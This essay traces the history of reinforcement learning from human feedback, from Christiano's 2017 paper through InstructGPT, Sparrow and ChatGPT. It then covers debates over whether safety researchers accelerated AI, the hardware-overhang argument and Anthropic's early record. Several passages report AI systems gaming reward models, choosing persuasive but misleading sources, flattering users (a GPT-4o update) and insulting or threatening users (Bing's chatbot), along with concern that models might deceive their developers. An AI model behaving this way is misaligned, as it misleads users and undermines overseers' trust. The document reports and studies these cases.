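Researchers had trained AI systems on human preferences before 2017, but only on fairly simple tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the method work with modern neural networks. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg. Paul Christiano had considered using feedback from a computer program instead of people, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing.

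*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) uses the example of a table-cleaning robot to explain the problem. Nobody knows how to define a clean table in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot that maximizes a rough definition may do something its designers didn't want. This was a standard worry in AI safety, and the paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on it.

The contractors who gave feedback read a description of the task in one or two sentences, then watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, usually in three to five seconds. On eight tasks with simulated robots, 700 choices were enough for the system to do nearly as well as one trained on the task's true score. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 choices each. In the driving game Enduro, the system beat one trained on the true score with the same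 kind of learning algorithm, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by making 900 choices themselves in less than an hour.

The method was also cheap. For an Atari game, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that the computing cost about $25 and 5,000 human choices cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano has said that before this, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. Safety researchers needed to overcome that objection because their more ambitious plans, such as debate, all relied on human judgments too. Once they had shown that the method was practical, companies could use it as well.

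Christiano and colleagues also found that the method could fail when they collected all the feedback at the start of training. A system learning Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally forever. They had to keep asking people for new comparisons as the system's behavior changed.

### Summaries and a web browser

Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI got RLHF working on language models in 2019, but the models summarized texts mostly by copying sentences from them. The labelers, who were paid to compare outputs, liked these summaries, but the researchers thought they were poor.

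*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) involved much more work with the labelers. The team, led by Christiano, gave the labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked how often they agreed with the researchers. It collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

They measured quality by how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, won 61 percent of the time. A model ten times its size, given only supervised training to imitate the Reddit authors' summaries, won 43 percent of the time. Part of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about five points.

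This comparison was still tilted toward human feedback. The labelers had spent thousands of hours on it, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have people write an equally careful set of summaries for the supervised model to imitate. Some of the human-feedback model's advantage may therefore have come from better data. The researchers also tested what happens when a model is trained too hard to maximize the reward model's score. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

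Christiano thought the refined version of RLHF looked ready for use in products, and some of the safety researchers on his team began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models.

Meanwhile, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) taught GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web with a text-only browser. Christiano and Beth Barnes had suggested the project. The work had a safety purpose, because a person comparing two long answers usually can't tell which has its facts right. WebGPT had to quote its sources so that labelers could check a claim against a passage without doing their own research.

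The researchers recorded about 6,000 examples of people using the browser and collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers. Labelers preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. But Nakano and colleagues warned that the training encouraged a model to choose sources that labelers would find convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence, and they suggested debate as a remedy. WebGPT was much like the AI search assistants that companies would soon sell.

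### InstructGPT and what it beat

OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, the model that wrote the frog story, to answer almost anything a customer might ask. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used for a first round of supervised training. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of many other requests. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. Most of the requests came from people using earlier versions of the model through OpenAI's website.

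The best-known result is that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues scored both models by how often labelers preferred their answers to those of a third model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with supervised training on the contractors' examples. The small model also scored higher than the original GPT-3 when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good behavior. The result doesn't mean that the small model beat a large one with supervised training.

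Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They preferred it to GPT-3 with a helpful prompt 71 percent of the time.

Human feedback also made the models somewhat safer. When InstructGPT had to work only from a given text, it made things up in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased. When users asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions. Although people strongly preferred the small InstructGPT model, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

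At first, RLHF lowered the models' scores on several standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text well. They wanted the tax to be low so that developers would have no reason to prefer unaligned models.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. They meant this to encourage alignment research, but the finding was equally useful to OpenAI commercially.

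### Sparrow and ChatGPT

DeepMind announced its own chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, which was built on a language model with 70 billion parameters and could search Google. Irving was the paper's senior author.

The main new idea in Sparrow was to break good behavior into 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Labelers compared answers as usual, and in a separate task tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule. Training rewarded Sparrow both for answers people preferred and for following the rules. In the final test, people got it to break the targeted rule in 8 percent of conversations. Training didn't help with some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The researchers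 had collected less data on these, partly to protect labelers from upsetting material.

DeepMind didn't release Sparrow to the public, and Anthropic was still holding back the assistant it had trained with RLHF.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT with slight differences in data collection. Jan Leike, who by then led the alignment team, later said that ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than earlier models. Developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. In his view, OpenAI had made the model better at doing what people wanted and put it in a chat window that anyone could open.

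Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. They couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. About 13 million people a day used it that month, more than twice as many as in December. Microsoft announced another large investment in OpenAI in January, which news reports put at $10 billion, and Google rushed to prepare a rival.

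### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

In early 2023, Christiano, who had left OpenAI two years before, defended his work on RLHF. He argued that researchers had to put basic solutions into practice before they could make progress on harder alignment problems. If nobody had tried RLHF, he argued, a warning that it would fail on superhuman systems would have persuaded few people and been impossible to test. He thought RLHF contributed little to AI companies' income at that point, because supervised training "works nearly as well". He also thought that withholding RLHF would only have made later progress more abrupt.

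Oliver Habryka was baffled that anyone could write this just after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success was due to RLHF.

Christiano replied that OpenAI's models had improved in other ways since GPT-3, and that the public hadn't noticed how good they already were. ChatGPT made the public notice because it was easy to use and OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary people. He thought it would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations.

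Several of the experiments compared supervised training with some use of human comparisons on models of the same size, so they bear directly on this disagreement:

| Source | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Reinforcement learning against supervised training alone | People preferred reinforcement learning 58% of the time |
| Nakano and colleagues | The best of 64 supervised answers, as chosen by the reward model, against a single supervised answer | People preferred the chosen answer 68% of the time |
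| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT against supervised training alone | People preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time |
| Glaese and colleagues | Reinforcement learning against supervised training, with reward models choosing the best of 8 answers in both cases | Sources supported 78% of answers against 76% |

InstructGPT's 73 percent is hard to reconcile with the claim that supervised training works nearly as well. But the other results suggest that reinforcement learning contributed less than the human comparisons did. With WebGPT, using the reward model to choose among many answers worked better than reinforcement learning, and combining the two added little. With Sparrow, once the reward models were choosing among eight answers, reinforcement learning barely improved how well sources supported the answers. Nakano and colleagues also found that carefully tuning the supervised model closed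 much of the gap they first saw.

The two sides weren't always comparing the same things, so their views are partly compatible. In 2022 OpenAI sold developers a model trained to imitate answers people had rated highly, and later one trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better, but the first had already benefited from human ratings. OpenAI could probably have made something like ChatGPT without RLHF if the term means only the reinforcement learning step, but ChatGPT depended much more on RLHF in the broader sense of training on what people prefer.

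The same labelers supplied InstructGPT's training data and judged its results, which may also have inflated its scores. But the model hadn't just learned the tastes of these 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In another test, a reward model predicted the choices of labelers it had learned from 72 percent of the time, and those of new labelers 70 percent of the time. However, the second group came from the same hiring companies and were also paid to judge answers to other people's requests. Their preferences don't show how many people would use a product or pay for it.

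Most of the requests also came from people already using a version of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So the researchers repeated the comparison on requests customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

### The evidence from Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using a model from OpenAI. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a natural experiment in which Microsoft had apparently used the next best method and got a product that he called "economically unviable".

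The preference scores in the table above have a weakness that fits his argument: they mostly measure the quality of a model's ordinary answers, while a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst ones. Another participant in the discussion suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly and does more to prevent terrible ones. Gwern likewise pointed out that average scores on tame tests are a poor guide to what a chatbot will do when thousands of people try to make it misbehave.

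A commenter agreed with Gwern that Microsoft had trained the model poorly, and thought that supervised training on highly rated answers could have done much better. Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, which the commenter hadn't seen in earlier OpenAI and Google models trained without RLHF. Unlike ChatGPT at the time, it could also search the web, so users could deliberately get their own text into its search results. Microsoft kept the chatbot running with a limit on conversation length, so it wasn't unviable for long. The episode is weak evidence for Habryka's claim, because the two chatbots differed in so many ways and Bing's training method is only a guess. Still, it shows how badly a chatbot can behave when a company gets this part of the training wrong, and why companies would pay for a reliable method.

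### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano never doubted that companies would adopt RLHF sooner or later. He thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have adopted it or something equally good, since Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. This didn't reassure Habryka, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if colleagues had told him that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted an example of a lab that had adopted RLHF without any connection to Christiano's circle. Anthropic didn't count, because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Sparrow is also weak evidence, because Irving had worked on human feedback with Christiano.

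In 2019, an academic group that included Florian Böhm and Iryna Gurevych independently trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings of news summaries and then used it for reinforcement learning. Others had tried human feedback on translation and dialogue. Any company could therefore have used the idea, though nobody else had applied it on OpenAI's scale.

Google and Meta were also building chatbots, but they used human feedback in simpler ways. Google used people's ratings to train LaMDA and rank its answers, and Meta collected feedback from conversations with BlenderBot 3. Glaese and colleagues noted that neither used reinforcement learning. Habryka can fairly point out that two of the richest AI companies hadn't adopted RLHF by the summer of 2022, five years after the first paper. But both were already training on human judgments and knew about the OpenAI papers. They probably wouldn't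 have needed many years to build a polished assistant from there, especially if a competitor was making money from one.

Habryka also complained about how people had defended the work beforehand. He remembered hearing that RLHF couldn't be a serious commercial bottleneck, because otherwise people who cared only about capabilities would have been working on it. ChatGPT is strong evidence against that argument. He remembered some of the same people also saying the work was valuable because it probably wouldn't happen without them.

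Christiano answered that the timing mattered. Companies would have developed RLHF later, once it was profitable, but because safety researchers did it first, they could start early on whatever came next. Those extra years were useful only if researchers could use them, and Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well with models of GPT-3's generation. He had underestimated, by a factor of about 100, how large models would have to be before debate and similar methods became interesting. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent those years on research better suited to small models. He regarded this as the most convincing argument that the work had little impact, and it weakens the recruits' justification for any acceleration they caused.

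### Weeks or months?

Habryka reached his $10 billion estimate by guessing that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years, so he thought it could easily account for $10 billion. Another participant thought the totals were too high, calculating that if four big companies spent $50 billion each, each would have to hire about 55,000 people.

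Christiano was willing to accept the figure once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He thought a 2 to 5 percent increase in AI investment might bring AGI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Allowing for everything else, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He expected the new money to go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending did, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between Google and Microsoft much worse.

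Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so by his figures RLHF brought AGI forward by one to four months. That is a lot for one technique, but far less than the two to four years that one of Ngo's critics gave as an upper limit on the whole safety community's effect. If the community did speed AI up by years, most of that must have come from founding labs and building larger models. Christiano agrees that the better case against the recruits rests on those activities. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

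Both men were guessing in early 2023, before they could see how much money would follow, and neither had a tested way to convert dollars of investment into weeks of faster AI progress. They also left out any effect RLHF had on AI before ChatGPT. Their estimates are still more useful than most in this debate because they gave their reasoning and readers can substitute their own numbers.

### When a safety score measures capability

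OpenAI described its work on InstructGPT as alignment, while many users saw a better product. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure how far safety and general capability overlap. They gave many language models a set of ordinary capability tests, combined each model's results into one score, and checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed those scores. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. A company could do better on these just by training a stronger model, and then present the result as progress on safety.

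TruthfulQA was one of the benchmarks on which scores rose with capability, though this had not always been the case. Nakano and colleagues found in 2021 that larger versions of WebGPT gave more answers that were both true and informative, while larger versions of GPT-3 did not. Human feedback may have been part of the reason truthfulness began to rise with capability. If so, a high correlation with capability doesn't make the original research worthless, but further work on the same benchmark probably adds little to what companies would achieve anyway.

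The 2024 results are for models that are now old, and they concern benchmarks rather than RLHF itself. They give some support to Raymond Arnold's argument that commercially useful safety work mostly replaces work that companies would have paid for. They also give safety researchers a practical test, which is whether scaling alone would have produced a better score.

### What RLHF does today

Human comparisons are still a normal part of training, though developers have found simpler ways to use them. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1 directly on pairs of answers, without reinforcement learning. That supports Christiano's view that there were good substitutes for the full procedure, although Meta still had to collect the comparisons. AI systems now also do much of the judging that contractors once did, a change Anthropic helped start.

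The reinforcement learning that developers have added since OpenAI's o1 relies largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. RLHF matters most where a program can't check the answer. It helps determine a model's tone, which requests it refuses, and how it handles questions on which reasonable people disagree.

The old weakness also remains. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, after users complained that it flattered them and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

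## Whether faster progress early on means slower progress later

Christiano argued that withholding RLHF would have slowed AI progress at first but made it more abrupt later. Other safety-motivated recruits defended bigger models and heavier investment in the same way. They worried about an overhang, which is a stock of unused resources, usually computing power, that could make AI progress sudden once someone exploits it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures an overhang by how far leading labs could quickly scale up their training if they wanted to and nobody stopped them.

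People who make the overhang argument accept that early work brings powerful AI sooner, but they claim that AI then improves more slowly once it reaches a given level. If AI reached that level in 2027 instead of 2031, there would have been four fewer years of progress in chips, so the next steps would take longer. That would leave more months in which AI is close to dangerous but not yet there.

A commenter on *What just happened?* restated the argument in this form. The commenter values those months because alignment research and politics should both be much easier when nearly dangerous models exist. Ngo had objected that things take time, so people who start earlier will have done more by any later date. The commenter agreed, but replied that this doesn't show how fast AI will be improving when it reaches the dangerous level.

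### Two worlds, four years apart

A toy model shows when the argument works. Suppose that capability depends only on

E = S × H × A

where S is what a company spends on its largest training run, H is the computing power a dollar buys, and A is the efficiency of the company's algorithms. All three start at 1. Serious investment in AI begins in year 0 in one world and in year 4 in the other. The growth rates are:

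- H doubles every two years in both worlds from year 0, because people want better chips for other purposes too.
- A doubles every year once serious investment begins.
- S quadruples every year once serious investment begins, then stops after four years at 256 times its starting value, because nobody will pay more.

E therefore grows about elevenfold a year while spending is rising, and a little less than threefold a year afterward. Suppose AI becomes alarming when E reaches about 16,000 and could cause a catastrophe at about 65,000.

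| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes alarming | Year 4.0 | Year 7.4 |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Year 5.3 | Year 8.0 |
| Time between the two levels | 16 months | 7 months |

The late world starts with chips that deliver four times the performance per dollar, so it goes through the alarming period while spending is still rising fast. In the early world, the extra money has run out by then, and further progress has to wait for better chips and algorithms. Starting early brings the catastrophic level forward by 32 months but lengthens the alarming period by nine months.

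For that to be a good trade, a month in the alarming period has to be worth at least 4.5 months before it. Christiano might well accept that. In 2023 he wrote that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. He also gave a more cautious example in which making AI look a year more advanced now brings powerful AI forward by only half a year. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the two effects cancel out.

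Even so, Christiano thought speeding up AI had probably gone from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3. He would have liked GPT-3 to arrive in 2010, when there was little money in the field and plenty of time to react. By 2023 he was using the overhang argument only to say that acceleration did less harm than it seemed to. He thought the argument applied best to fairly obvious ideas such as RLHF, because companies would adopt them quickly once they had a reason to.

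### The assumption that flips the answer

The early start helps in this example only because spending has peaked in one world and not in the other. If AI instead became alarming when E was 256 and catastrophic when E was 1,024, both worlds would reach these levels while spending was still quadrupling, and both would take seven months to get from one to the other. The early start would then bring catastrophe 41 months closer without adding any time between alarm and catastrophe.

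The benefit also disappears if the dangerous levels are very high. Both worlds will have stopped raising their spending long before reaching them, and both will take 16 months. An early start therefore helps only if powerful AI needs so much computing power that an early world exhausts its budget before reaching it, but not so much that a late world does too.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gets a similar result from a more detailed simulation. Investing earlier doesn't change the top speed if spending will peak before AI begins to improve explosively, but if the explosion begins first, investing more beforehand makes it significantly faster.

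Defenders can partly rescue the argument by questioning the growth rates. One of Ngo's critics thinks the supply of chips would have sped up whenever the race began, and more so if it had begun later. Suppose that companies in the late world, with better chips and richer investors, raise their spending sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. They then get from 256 to 1,024 in a little over four months, so the early start lengthens this period by less than three months. It still brings catastrophe forward by 31 months, and a month in the alarming period would have to be worth 13.5 earlier ones to make up for that.

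### Early success brought in the money

The toy model also treats spending as independent of AI progress. But investors pay for bigger training runs because earlier models impressed them, and ChatGPT impressed them a great deal. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. By then, five technology companies were spending more on buildings and equipment than the whole world invested in oil and gas production.

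These figures weaken the overhang argument because they suggest that spending was still far from its peak. Christiano had argued that it would be much better for the training runs that produced transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since a company already spending $10 billion has less room for a sudden increase. But this holds only if spending has a limit not far above $10 billion. If investors respond to success at each level by funding the next, early spending mostly makes later spending happen sooner.

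A commenter replied that chip factories are already running at capacity, so more money can't produce more chips any sooner. This limit on growth may hold for a year or two, since factories take years to build, but investors are trying to remove it. Ngo's example is Situational Awareness, an investment fund whose founder once worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2026 the fund put $400 million into breaking a bottleneck in chip production.

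Another commenter once found the argument "extremely convincing" but now counts recent events as reasonable evidence against it. This commenter thinks that if the excitement over language models had started four years later, the four more years of chip improvements wouldn't have made progress much faster. Sam Marks, who defends much of the recruits' other work, has also given up on the argument.

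### A reason to speed up everything

Ngo complains more generally that people have used the argument for almost every input to AI. Anyone who defends speeding up one input has to assume that another will stay scarce and slow progress later. Christiano applied this reasoning to larger training runs, RLHF and investment in AI agents, and Altman applied it to algorithms. Safety advocates in Washington have meanwhile worked to get visas for AI researchers, and some people in AI governance are considering a Europe-wide AI project. Ngo calls the result a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever nobody in the safety community has yet decided to work on.

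Each of these projects could be reasonable on its own, but together they leave very little to slow AI down later. The three chatbot teams made the same mistake when they didn't account for one another's releases.

Ngo described chips as a fallback that people turned to when their other arguments failed. One of the argument's defenders objected that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had already treated surplus hardware as the main worry and surplus algorithms as possible but less likely. This correction to the history is fair, and it also means that the argument depends heavily on chips remaining scarce.

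*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects the argument even on the assumption that chips are scarce, because the slow period could still end very suddenly. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might discover algorithms that let a thousand smarter copies run on the same machines. Or the scarce computing power might be what's needed to train the AI, in which case the company could use all those chips to run copies of it once training ends.

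The website's other objection is that alignment research may consist of steps that people have to take one after another, in which case having better models to study doesn't make up for having fewer years. In the first version of the toy model, the early world has 41 fewer months before AI becomes alarming. Arnold wanted researchers to have that time for problems nobody could yet demonstrate.

### Algorithms now matter more than chips

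Recent evidence suggests that scarce chips slow AI progress less than the argument's defenders once expected. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that better algorithms have been the main source of capability gains in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure.

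The toy model assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If the toy model uses that rate, and the dangerous levels are raised so that spending still peaks at the same point, the early start adds three months to the alarming period instead of nine.

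The gain might be smaller still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, compared with about three times a year in an older study. This estimate comes from the cheapest models to match a level of capability, so it may overstate how fast the most advanced models improve. If it did apply to them, the gain would be less than two months.

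Companies also need chips to discover better algorithms, however, because they have to test their ideas. Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a close connection, in which the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. If capability in the toy model worked like that, progress would slow to a fifth of its former rate when spending peaked. The early world would then have 34 months between the two levels and the late world would have seven, which would be a very strong case for starting early.

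There is no sign so far of the predicted slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. This doesn't refute the overhang argument, because progress at this stage might have been even faster if it had started later. But it counts against the expectation that the rush of 2020 to 2023 would use up the easy gains, since bigger gains followed.

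### What happens when AI does the research

A harder problem for the overhang argument is that AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents independently completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only a quarter of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

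Development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving their own software, faster and faster, without more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but he points out that people who do can't also believe that a shortage of chips will keep the last stage slow. In his view, the work they justified as reducing the hardware overhang would have directly brought the singularity closer.

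The commenter who restated the argument replied that even a software-only singularity needs chips. The AIs doing the research use them to think and to run experiments, so with fewer chips there would be fewer AI researchers, and they would get less done. The OpenAI researchers who use agents most already spend as much as $23,000 a day on them, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks a software-only singularity is likely, has half-jokingly suggested culling the world's AI chips to slow it down.

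If the speed of automated research is proportional to the square root of the number of chips, a world with a quarter as many chips would take twelve months to complete a stage that would otherwise take six. Those six extra months could be extremely valuable. Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, the world could see more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer.

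Another commenter accepted the reply but thought the timing had turned out almost as badly as it could. Starting early was meant to get through the rapid growth in hardware before AI took over the research. Instead, spending on chips looks likely to grow fastest over the next two or three years, when AI may also be taking over.

The defenders are probably still right that faster progress early on means slower progress later. A world that started four years later would have had its own investment boom at the same stage, plus four more years of ordinary progress in chips, so its automated researchers would have had more computing power. But the effect looks small compared with the years lost by starting early. In the toy model, an early start recovers a few months at most if algorithms provide most of the gains and spending is still climbing.

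### What would settle it

The most important unknown is whether spending on chips levels off before AI can do most AI research. Company accounts will show the spending. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of research activity. Christiano thinks full automation could take from several months to several years. If it comes in 2028 while spending is still rising steeply, the early start will have gained very little time. If data center construction stalls in 2027 and automation takes until 2032, the defenders will have a much better case.

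It would also help to know how much faster automated research goes with more chips. A lab could test this by giving identical teams of AI agents the same research problems but different amounts of computing power. If ten times the computing power made them only slightly faster, a smaller stock of chips would offer little protection against rapid progress.

Labs have begun to publish some of the relevant numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic have released curves showing how their models' loss has fallen over the years, but these leave out gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power.

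The best evidence is still private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

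## Whether Anthropic behaved differently from other labs

A careful lab and an ordinary company protecting its lead would both redact evidence like METR's, and much of Anthropic's history is ambiguous in the same way. Even so, Anthropic is the clearest test of the recruits' strategy, because its founders left OpenAI over safety, used safety to attract staff and investors, and controlled the company from the start. If it matters who runs a frontier lab, Anthropic's behavior should be visibly different from other labs'.

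### Leaving OpenAI

Eight people founded Anthropic in January 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Ben Mann, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Several had worked on GPT-3 or the scaling laws, so the group that left OpenAI over safety included some of the people who best knew how to make models larger. Dario Amodei later said they believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scaling alone wouldn't make them safe. He had expected OpenAI to be slow to release what his team built, but it began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the paper on it, and he reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.

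*Core Views on AI Safety*, which the founders published in March 2023, repeats the argument they had used at OpenAI, that safety researchers need the most capable models. It adds that a lab with those models can also influence regulation and the habits of the industry. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other labs copy a careful one because customers, recruits and governments come to expect the same care. However, a lab can stay at the frontier only if it finds the money to spend as much as its rivals.

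Anthropic's funding came at first mostly from people who worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round in May 2021, in which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round in April 2022. About $500 million of that came from FTX, which received non-voting shares in Anthropic. FTX collapsed that November. Google and Amazon soon became the main backers, and by the end of 2024 Amazon alone had committed $8 billion.

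If Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would have invested in his place, the safety-minded investors mainly gave the founders about two years before anyone pressed them for profits.

### Building an assistant in order to align it

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, came out in December 2021. Its researchers wanted to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper said that the lack of capable general-purpose AI had once been a good excuse for not working on alignment directly, but that large language models had removed that excuse.

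Ngo objects, in *What just happened?*, that Anthropic was inventing the assistant to have something to align, rather than making an existing kind of assistant better behaved. He finds it "ironic to the point of absurdity" that the company described building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly. In a second paper, published in April 2022, Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF. OpenAI had published InstructGPT the month before, and DeepMind announced Sparrow five months later. It was impossible to tell from these three projects which lab had been founded over safety.

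Anthropic then began to hand the judging over to AI. In its Constitutional AI paper of December 2022, a model compared answers using a list of written principles, replacing many human comparisons. In later papers, models wrote tests for other models and searched those models for faults. Ngo's impression is that Anthropic now relies on AI help so widely that it can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it. The company's defenders can answer that people can't read millions of transcripts, and that Irving's debate proposal also used AI to supervise AI, though Barnes had found in experiments that debate had a serious flaw.

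Ngo praises some of Anthropic's early research, especially the work of Olah's team on how neural networks function internally. He also liked a paper on how well language models can assess their own knowledge. But he thinks there is now very little research of this kind compared with work that is called alignment but improves the product.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and released it in March 2023. *Core Views* explains that Anthropic preferred to use the model for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. No law or rival required this restraint. The delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it now seems, since nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be and a small company would have struggled to serve 100 million people. But Anthropic still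 gave up the chance to release a chatbot before OpenAI did.

The same document contains the sentence that people quote most often against the company. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It added that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Taken literally, these statements cover publishing research and demonstrating capabilities, and neither rules out training or selling the strongest model in the world.

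Some people heard a stronger promise. Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern, who talked with Amodei in late October 2022, similarly came away thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models to study but sell only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard. When an outsider later mentioned Moskovitz's belief to a group of Anthropic employees, some replied that this had never been an explicit commitment, though they thought it had described the company's priorities for a while.

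Both accounts rest on conversations, and Amodei may have sincerely described a plan he later changed. Still, two people who knew the subject well drew the same conclusion, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. Anthropic benefited from their belief and did little to correct it.

Anthropic gave investors a different message. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, a month after *Core Views*, the company proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It said that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

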